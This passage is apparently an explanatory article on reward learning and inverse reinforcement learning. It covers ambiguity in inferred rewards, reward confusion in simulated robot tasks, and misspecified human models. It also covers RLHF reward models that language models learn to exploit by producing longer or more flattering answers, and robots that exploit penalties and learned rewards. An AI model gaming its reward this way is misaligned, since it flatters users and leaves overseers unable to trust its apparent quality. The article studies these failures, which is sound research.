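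The choice depends on units. If the teacher records "in room B" as 10 instead of 1, the woman with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has weights 0.6 and 0.08. After rescaling, hiding the button gives a risk of 0.99 and hiding the room gives 0.13, although her preferences haven't changed. The blocks in the grids were all on the same scale, so the experiments avoided this problem. A teacher who knows her weights well enough to calculate the risk also hardly needs the learner to infer them. In practice, people would have to rely on a rough judgement of which missing feature matters most.

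### Features that travel with the real cause

An observer can also infer the wrong reward when the supplied features include the real cause, if another supplied feature usually accompanies it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion* when the learned reward depends on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. The paper also describes agents in the video game CoinRun, which can confuse running to the right with getting the coin because the coin was always on the right during training. Unlike in reward confusion, those agents had a correct reward but learned the wrong behaviour from it.

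Suppose the true reward is x, a number between 0 and 1, and a second feature z nearly always equals x in the recorded trajectories. A learned reward of 0.9x + 0.1z ranks almost every pair of trajectories correctly. A successful trajectory, with both features at 1, scores 1, but a robot that finds a way to raise z to 20 while x stays at 0 scores 2. The robot searches for whatever scores highest, so a weight too small to affect any test on the recorded data can decide what it does.

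In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulation. In their three main tasks, a robot had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They made trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's policy, then used the true reward to pick the better one in each pair. They then trained a neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons and trained a new policy on the network's reward. The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward.

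| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones. In the feeding task, for example, the failing policy scored 277 and the successful one 124. The problem was therefore in the rewards rather than in the policy training. The accuracy figures did not reveal this because the test comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data.

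In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth and then keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, good trajectories happened to be slightly faster, so the network put a small positive weight on speed, and the arm folded up and spun.

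More data helped only sometimes. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent in the feeding task, but only from 4 to 10 per cent in the reaching task. The network did better on a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the reward it learned for the robot was roughly right.

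In the reaching task, performance improved greatly, and almost linearly, as the researchers removed joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. That input is relevant, so a person checking the features for relevance would have approved it, but the network had combined it into the wrong formula.

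Removing a relevant input, the food's location, from the reward network cut success in the feeding task from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without the food's location, succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The missing input therefore prevented the network from learning the correct reward from comparisons, even though the robot could do the task without it.

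Noise in the comparisons made the learned behaviour worse without lowering the accuracy much. Some models that agreed with 99.5 per cent of held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than models that agreed with 98.5 per cent. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards in the feeding task. The reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect comparisons on the recorded data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that robots visited while learning from these rewards (0.164 against 0.130).

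When the researchers penalised the robot for straying from situations like those in the data, it found ways to exploit the penalty as well, and performance got worse. In the scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to help, but performance rose sharply once a person supplied the network with an extra input feature that showed whether the robot had completed a scratch.

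The researchers chose these simulated tasks, which used artificial comparisons, because they knew learned rewards went wrong on them. So the results don't show how often this happens in general, but they do show that accuracy on held-out comparisons is poor evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

### Length and flattery in language models

Companies that train language models have a version of the same problem. They train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody lists features for the reward model. It usually computes its score from an existing language model's internal representation of the answer, which encodes length and tone along with content.

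According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), standard reward models can give higher scores to longer or more flattering answers for reasons unrelated to quality, and language models learn to exploit this. One earlier remedy splits the score into separate parts for quality and length, and another, from 2025, discourages the score from depending on flattery and other named attributes. Such methods require a developer to list in advance what should not affect the score, and that list can be incomplete too.

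Yang and colleagues try to avoid the list. Their method, CausalRM, divides the representation of each answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Training pursues several aims at once:

- The causal part should predict which answer people chose while carrying as little other information as possible.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's choices from the non-causal part, and the model learns to make that part useless for guessing.
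- The two parts together should contain enough to reconstruct the original representation, so that the model can't simply throw information away.

They tested it on mathematics and dialogue with models of about 7 billion parameters. They report more accurate reward models, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and flattery than with earlier methods.

The training aims do not guarantee that the two parts match their names. If people in the data tended to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, whether or not they cared about it. The second aim then pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the first gives the model a reason to keep it in the causal part. The limit on information may remove length from the causal part if it adds little once the model has captured quality, and the reported results suggest that this happens to some extent.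 But if length and quality always rise together in the comparisons, the data cannot show whether people wanted length or quality. To find out, developers would have to show people answers of equal quality and different length.

### A complete list and a wrong model of the person

Even when the list of features is complete and no feature masks another, the observer can infer the wrong reward if he is wrong about how the woman chooses actions based on her rewards.

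Imagine that she gets 1 for each press of b and 2 for each step she begins in room B. He lists both features and watches her before and after the electrician swaps the wires, which is enough to determine both weights. But he assumes a discount factor of 0.5, and hers is really 0.9. Her log-odds of pressing b are 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 under the original wiring and 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 after the swap. His equations are

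w_press + 0.5·w_B = 2.8

w_press − 0.5·w_B = −0.8

The inferred weights are 1 for the button, which is right, and 3.6 for the room, nearly twice the true figure. The fit is again perfect. If a machine gave up three presses of b to get her one extra step in room B, she would be a point worse off, but the inferred reward would rise by 0.6.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors of this kind are harmless. One of its standards is that the inferred reward should rank all policies in the same order as the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward (as with the faulty lift).

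A short lemma then shows that the observer's model tolerates the person's real behaviour if and only if, for every reward she might have, she does what his model predicts for some equivalent reward. Of the three changes, only multiplication affects a noisily rational person's behaviour, and it has the same effect as changing her noise level. So an observer who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about the noise level and still get the ranking right. If the woman who likes the button has a σ of 0.8 and he assumes 1, he infers a reward of 1.25 for each press instead of 1, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If he is wrong about anything else, then for at least some rewards he will either get the ranking wrong or see behaviour that his model cannot produce.

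That standard treats a slightly wrong ranking and a completely wrong one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two rewards are. They find the smallest equivalent version of each reward, using shaping and changes that preserve averages, then scale it to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. Two rewards that rank all policies alike are at distance 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be misleading, because doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing the ranking. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the reward.

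The discount factor shows how this can happen. The woman who gets 1 for each press of b has a true discount factor of 0.5, but the observer might assume 0.51. If he watches her only under the original wiring, with both features on his list, he accepts any weights with w_press + 0.51·w_B = 1. One such pair is w_press = −101 and w_B = 200. With her real discount factor, those weights make pressing b worth −101 + 0.5 × 200 = −1 compared with pressing a. They rank every policy in the opposite order to her true reward, which puts them at the maximum distance of 1, although his discount factor was wrong by only 2 per cent. However small his error δ is, a weight of 2/δ on room B produces the same reversal.

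Few people would believe weights that large, and an algorithm that penalizes large weights would not select them. A shorter feature list can also limit the error. If the woman cares only about the room and "in room B" is the only feature, an assumed discount factor of 0.51 gives a weight of 1.96 instead of 2. The large error appears when the model is slightly wrong and the data leave the reward undetermined, because the model's error then admits rewards from far along the line. Skalse and Abate allow for this kind of prior knowledge by defining tolerance relative to the set of rewards the observer is willing to consider.

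People depart from the standard models in many known ways. Besides hyperbolic discounting, Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are often sensitive to risk, whereas most IRL methods assume they are indifferent to it. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options a person had, an error that can be catastrophic. For example, if the door to a better room was locked but the observer thinks it was open, he will conclude that the person didn't want to go there.

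In a 2021 empirical study, Chan and colleagues tried many models of human bias from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that the study confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves, which is somewhat encouraging. The theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so they don't contradict this finding.

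## Whether choosing features resolves the ambiguity or moves it

An economist and a machine-learning researcher can each take the usual record from the two rooms, apply a standard method from their own field, and get a single reward. The economist anchors button a at zero in both rooms and finds that the woman gets 1 for each press of b. The machine-learning researcher might use adversarial IRL, a method that Kang examines in detail. It trains a machine to imitate the woman and a classifier to tell her steps from the machine's. The classifier scores each step with

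g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is supposed to be the reward and the other two terms are potential shaping. If the imitation becomes perfect and actions have certain results, the score must equal the logarithm of her probability of taking that action. In the two rooms, the only g that satisfies this makes room B worth 2 more than room A, so this researcher concludes that she likes the room.

Both answers fit the record perfectly, and each is unique (up to a constant) under its own assumptions. But after the electrician swaps the wires, she would press b 73 per cent of the time under one answer and 27 per cent under the other. The economist allowed no reward for button a, while the machine-learning researcher allowed no reward for either button. Kang shows that adversarial IRL can separate the reward from the shaping only if the reward depends on the state alone, the result of each action is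 certain, the states are well enough connected, and training reaches a perfect match. If the reward term g may also depend on the action, the ambiguity returns.

Kang concludes that resolving the ambiguity requires restricting the reward's form or normalising it. In the two-room example, one can go further and argue that choosing features only moves the ambiguity to the choice of features. An observer can take any compatible pair of weights, such as 0.5 for the button and 1 for the room, and make the weighted sum his only feature, "comfort", with a weight of 1. Every compatible reward can be turned into a single feature this way, so choosing among these features is as hard as choosing among the rewards.

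Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the extreme case, in which a model's only feature is "goodness". They set it aside because anyone who could supply that feature would already know what the person values.

### Inferring the features along with the weights

Perhaps the data could choose the features. Shehab and colleagues try this in their 2025 work on rewards that change over time. They write the reward at step t as

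r_t = Uα_t

where U is a table with one column for each feature, and α_t holds the weights at that step. The weights can change but the features can't. The observer doesn't know the features, the weights or how many features there are.

Searching for U and α_t together is difficult because they are multiplied together. Shehab and colleagues instead place the rewards for all the steps side by side in one matrix, [r₀ r₁ … r_{T−1}]. If two features are enough, every column is a weighted sum of those two features, so the matrix has rank at most 2. They therefore look for the compatible rewards whose matrix has the lowest rank. This is also hard to compute, so in practice they minimise a standard substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The columns of the solution give the features.

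This procedure finds a span, but many lists of features have the same span. For any invertible matrix M,

Uα = (UM)(M⁻¹α)

so an observer can mix the features and undo the mixing in the weights. In the two rooms, he could replace "press b" and "in room B" with their sum and their difference. The woman who likes the button then has weights of ½ and ½, and the woman who likes the room has weights of 1 and −1. Their rewards are the same as before, so every prediction is too.

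The mixing does matter if someone wants to know what the features mean. A person could easily answer a question about room B, but not one about "button minus room". If the observer deleted that feature, he could no longer express either woman's reward. Any rule that favours short explanations also depends on the mixing, because describing a liking for the room takes one feature in the original list and two in the new one.

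Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of features fit equally well. They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, where the weights an agent placed on a home square and a water square drifted over 50 steps. They used the true features to choose the best-matching mixture of the recovered ones, then compared the two. The close match is good evidence that the method found the right span, but an observer without the true features couldn't have picked out "home" and "water" within it.

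To test transfer, the researchers also had each method learn from the agent's exact policy in the open grid, then added barriers or "sticky" squares that the agent usually failed to leave. The table shows the log-likelihood that each policy gives to behaviour that is optimal under the true reward. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
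| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| From an earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From maximum-entropy IRL with the true features and fixed weights | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the best possible score in both grids. The last method did worse than copying the old policy, even though it had the true features, because it wrongly assumed that the weights never changed.

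The low-rank criterion depends on the reward changing over time. In the endless two-room problem, the reward never changes, so all the columns of the matrix are identical. Every compatible reward has rank 1, and the criterion can't distinguish liking the button from liking the room. It would also merge two features whose weights always rose and fell in proportion.

Scarce data may also make the inferred list of features too short. The low-rank method looks for the simplest reward that the data allow, and so does Shehab and colleagues' other algorithm, which finds the fewest changes in a reward. That algorithm recovered all five changes from 8 million trajectories but only about one from 200,000.

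### From a name to a function

People usually just name a feature, but the robot needs a numerical value for it in every situation. Suppose a woman says she doesn't want cups near her laptop, and that 10 centimetres is definitely near and 60 is definitely not. One function that fits falls steadily from 1 at 10 centimetres to 0 at 60. Another drops from 1 to 0 at 30 centimetres. For a cup 40 centimetres away, the first gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, so two robots with the same named feature and the same weight could carry the cup along different paths.

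Learning the function from examples is therefore a second inference with its own set of compatible answers, as it was with feature traces.

This second problem is probably easier than the first. The woman can judge a cup's position by itself, without considering what will happen next, so the ambiguity from potential shaping doesn't arise. She can also judge positions that she would never choose. So even if naming a feature only moves the ambiguity, the evidence needed to resolve it may be easier to get.

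Nobody names the features in the reward models used to train language models. According to Yang and colleagues, the last step is typically a single linear layer, so the score is a weighted sum of features that come from the language model's earlier training. Developers can adjust these features while training the reward model, but only by using the same comparisons that must also determine the weights.

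### Evidence that the button presses lack

Asking a person which features matter to her gives the observer evidence that her behaviour doesn't contain. If the woman says she doesn't care which room she is in, the observer can set w_B to 0, and the equation w_press + 0.5·w_B = 1 then gives a weight of 1 for pressing the button.

Asking a person which features matter to her helps only if her answer is true, and people sometimes leave out a feature because they weren't thinking about it. If a programmer instead lists whatever is easy to measure, he has mostly moved the ambiguity into the choice of features, since nothing connects his list to her preferences. If she has checked the list herself, it does provide information about them.

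Behaviour can also show that a list of features is wrong. If "in room B" is the only feature, pressing b has the same advantage over pressing a in both rooms, so the log-odds of pressing b must also be the same. Suppose she presses b 73 per cent of the time in room A and 88 per cent in room B, which are log-odds of about 1 and 2. No weight on that feature can produce this difference, so if the behavioural model is right, the list must be wrong.

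The original wiring gives two log-odds, one for each room, and observing her under both wirings gives four. Each weight, or combination of weights, that the behaviour determines uses up one of these log-odds, and each one left over is a test of this kind that the list could fail.

| What the observer allows in the reward | Tests with the original wiring | Tests with both wirings |
|---|---|---|
| In room B | 1 | 3 |
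| In room B, press b | 1 | 2 |
| A separate reward for b in each room, with a fixed at zero | 0 | 2 |
| Any reward for each button in each room | 0 | 1 |

The economist's anchor, in the third row, fits any behaviour under one wiring, but behaviour under two wirings can show that it is false. For example, if the woman likes the room, no anchored reward explains her behaviour both before and after the swap.

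A wrong list passes every test if its span contains a reward that fits the behaviour in every observed environment. For example, "in room B" passes for the woman who likes the button until somebody changes the wiring. A list that wrongly omits rain passes in every environment where nobody's actions affect how much rain she gets. Small errors can also pass because the observed log-odds are estimates. With 2,000 presses in each room, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so he could easily miss a true difference of 0.1.

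Some wrong feature lists still predict behaviour correctly. Suppose the only feature is the sum of 1 for pressing b, −1 for arriving in room B and 2 for being there. This is a shaped version of the button reward, so it predicts her behaviour correctly however the electrician connects the wires, as long as her discount factor stays at 0.5.

The observer can't tell from a failed test what to fix. Log-odds of 1 in room A and 2 in room B could mean that a feature is missing, or that "in room B" is the right list but the woman's choices are twice as noisy in room A. If he decides that a feature is missing, he can fit the data perfectly with either the list "press b" and "press b while in room B" or the list "in room B" and "press b while in room B".

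Using the same features in several tasks makes a feature list easier to test, because each new environment adds log-odds to fit without adding weights. A feature that someone taught a robot in one kitchen can be used to make predictions about the next, and those predictions can turn out wrong. But a new task can expose a missing feature only if that feature doesn't always vary together with the listed ones. If a laptop is always beside its owner, testing in more kitchens won't show which of the two the robot should avoid.

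### Choosing well when several rewards remain

Some researchers no longer aim for a unique reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward and treat it as the true one. These methods don't estimate how much could go wrong if that reward is wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli describe a use of the reward by a set of options x and a loss L(r,x), which is what choosing x would cost if r were the true reward. They then choose the option whose worst-case loss is smallest:

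min over x of [ max over compatible r of L(r,x) ]

They call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use.

Suppose an observer of the two rooms knows that neither weight is negative. The compatible rewards then range from putting weight only on the button to putting weight only on the room. He wants to program a machine to act for the woman, starting in room A.

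With the original wiring, always pressing b is best under every compatible reward, so the uninformativeness is 0. After the swap, always pressing b earns 2 points if she likes the button and 0 if she likes the room, and always pressing a does the reverse. Tossing a coin at each step earns 1 point in either case and is never more than 1 point short of the best. No other policy guarantees a smaller loss, so the uninformativeness is 1.

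By comparison, the maximum-entropy software described earlier returned weights of 0.8 for the button and 0.4 for the room. A machine acting on those weights after the swap would always press b and could lose 2 points.

Skalse and colleagues' earlier framework would show only that the data are good enough for the original wiring but not for the new one. Lazzati and Metelli's number also measures how serious the problem is, which helps someone decide whether to collect more data.

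The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. With this loss, the robust estimate is halfway between the smallest and largest differences that the compatible rewards allow. After the swap, always pressing b could be anywhere from 2 points better than always pressing a to 2 points worse. The robust estimate is therefore 0, which could be off by up to 2 points.

If the user wants a reward itself, the robust choice can be a reward that is incompatible with the data. Suppose a friend tells the observer that the woman cares about the button or the room, but not both. The reward that minimises the greatest possible distance from the true reward is halfway between the two possibilities, 0.5 for the button and 1 for the room, even though the observer knows that this reward is false. Lazzati and Metelli call this property rather counterintuitive, since other researchers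 look for a reward among those compatible with the data.

The method protects the observer only if the true reward is in the set he starts with. If his only feature is "in room B", only one reward is compatible, so he calculates a worst-case loss of 0 after the swap, even though a woman who likes the button would lose 2 points. The method also needs bounded rewards. Lazzati and Metelli keep them between 0 and 1. With unlimited weights, the worst-case loss in this example would be unbounded.

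*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) treats compatibility as a matter of degree. It uses the score mentioned earlier, which is how far the person's total under a given reward falls short of the best possible total. The noisily rational woman presses b 73 per cent of the time, so under the button reward she earns 1.46 out of a possible 2 and falls short by 0.54. Starting from room A, she falls short by the same amount under every reward that fits her behaviour exactly. Under a reward that took away 1 point for each press of b, she would fall short by 1.46.

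A reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect score, because every behavior then earns the same total and none falls short of the best possible. Lazzati and colleagues also cover people whose shortfall is known to lie within some range. If an observer knows that a person falls short by at least 0.5, the observer can reject the zero reward, because it implies a shortfall of 0.

The algorithm requires someone to supply features in which the rewards and transitions are linear. The exploration it needs then grows roughly with the square of the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

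### When an economist's normalisation matters

Rawat and Rust observe that economists infer rewards mainly to predict the effects of new policies, while machine-learning researchers mainly want to train agents. An economist therefore needs to know which predictions depend on her choice of anchor, and she can work this out using the algebra of potential shaping.

Suppose a firm decides each year whether to operate. Opening costs 12, operating earns 3 a year, and a firm that closes can sell its premises for 10. The discount factor is 0.9. The economist doesn't know about the sale, so she sets the payoff from not operating to zero, whether the firm is currently open or closed.

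Her estimates have to make up for the missing 10 by adding 9 to the payoff in the year a firm opens, because the firm can sell the premises a year later. They also have to subtract 1 in each later year, because waiting another year to sell for 10 costs the firm 1.

| Payoff | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Operate in the first year | −9 | 0 |
| Operate in a later year | 3 | 2 |
| Close | 10 | 0 |
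| Stay closed | 0 | 0 |

The two sets of payoffs predict exactly the same choices. In the estimates, the cost of opening appears to be 2 instead of 12.

If the government pays each firm 1 to open, the economist's prediction is still correct. The subsidy adds the same amount to the true and estimated payoffs, so they still differ only by potential shaping. She also predicts each firm's gain correctly, because shaping changes the firm's value by the same amount before and after the subsidy.

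If a new technology halves the cost of opening, she predicts a saving of 1, but the true saving is 6. In general, the anchor usually affects predictions about a percentage of an estimated payoff, but not predictions about a known sum of money.

Her estimates also mislead her if the consequences of operating change. Suppose floods start to destroy the premises of one in five operating firms each year. The true model accounts for the lost sale, but her estimates count the sale in the firm's first year and don't subtract it after a flood. They therefore overstate the payoff from operating by 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 a year. A change in the discount factor can mislead her in a similar way.

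A wrong anchor is harmless if it is wrong by the same amount in every state. If closed firms also received 10 for each year they didn't operate, her estimates would differ from the truth only by a constant, and she could predict the effects of the floods correctly. But only an open firm has premises to sell, so the anchor is wrong by different amounts for open and closed firms.

By this reasoning, the Danish forecasts described earlier are probably not very sensitive to an anchor, because a tax cut is a known sum of money. The economists still have to infer how much money matters to drivers and assume that cars will age and break down as they did before.

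### Interpreting feedback without knowing the person's features

Developers often train an AI system by having people rate what it does. These people may judge it by features the developers don't know, and may be wrong about what it did. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could infer that they valued grasping.

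Lang and Forré model this with two lists of numbers for each piece of behaviour. The first gives the true strength of each of the evaluator's features, and the second gives the strength she believes each has. Applying her weights to the first list gives the behaviour's true value, and applying them to the second gives her rating. The learner receives both lists and the ratings, and has to infer the weights.

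Ambiguity remains if the weights can change in a way that leaves every rating the same but alters the value of some possible behaviour. This cannot happen if the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the strengths the rater believed she saw in the behaviours she rated.

In one example, a person rates computer code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. Her ratings then give no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities, so a reward learned from those ratings could even assign vulnerabilities a positive value. If she also rates a piece in which she notices a vulnerability, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the first one.

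Suppose a rater values valid code at 3 points and a vulnerability at −5. She gives 3 to valid code whose vulnerability she misses and −2 to similar code whose vulnerability she notices. A learner given what she noticed can infer the value of −5. If the learner instead assumes she noticed both vulnerabilities, the two pieces of code have identical features but different ratings, which no weights could explain.

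In practice, nobody has an exact list of the evaluator's features, so Lang and Forré ask what conditions a learner's own features must meet to replace them. A learner's model *covers* the evaluator's if, for any weights the evaluator might put on her features, some weights on the learner's features give every behaviour the same value and every observation the same rating. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any weights that fit the evaluator's ratings give the right values, so the learner doesn't need to identify her features.

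Coverage is guaranteed if there is a fixed linear formula that converts the learner's feature strengths into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. The learner doesn't need to know the formula. Mixing the features made them hard to interpret in Shehab and colleagues' method, but it does no harm here because a linear formula can undo it.

A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own model. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around four squares and can press a button on one of them. The evaluator sees the scene from below, so she can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. She also doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected, so she distinguishes only 11 combinations of position and action. A learner that distinguishes all 80 combinations covers her model. But it can't rule out a reward of 1 for pressing in one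 position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, because she can't tell the two apart, so her ratings would be the same.

Building two assumptions into the learner removes the ambiguity: she values mirror images equally, and only pressing can earn a reward. These are still assumptions about her values, but they are much easier to defend than a complete list of her features.

For real systems, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representation of a very capable AI model as the learner's features. They cite evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly. The learner also needs a second version of the representation that reflects what the evaluator believes, including her mistakes. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, but call this part of the proposal the most speculative. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't test whether features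 obtained this way would cover a real person's. If the representation contained 4,000 numbers that varied independently, and nothing else restricted the weights, the evaluator would have to rate at least 4,000 pieces of behaviour to determine them.

A learner's model can give a unique answer even if it omits features the evaluator uses. Suppose the learner's features include syntax errors, simplicity and validity but not vulnerabilities. Only one set of weights fits the first four ratings perfectly, and it gives the vulnerable code the full 3 points. The fifth rating exposes the problem, because two pieces of code with the same features now have different ratings, 3 and −2.
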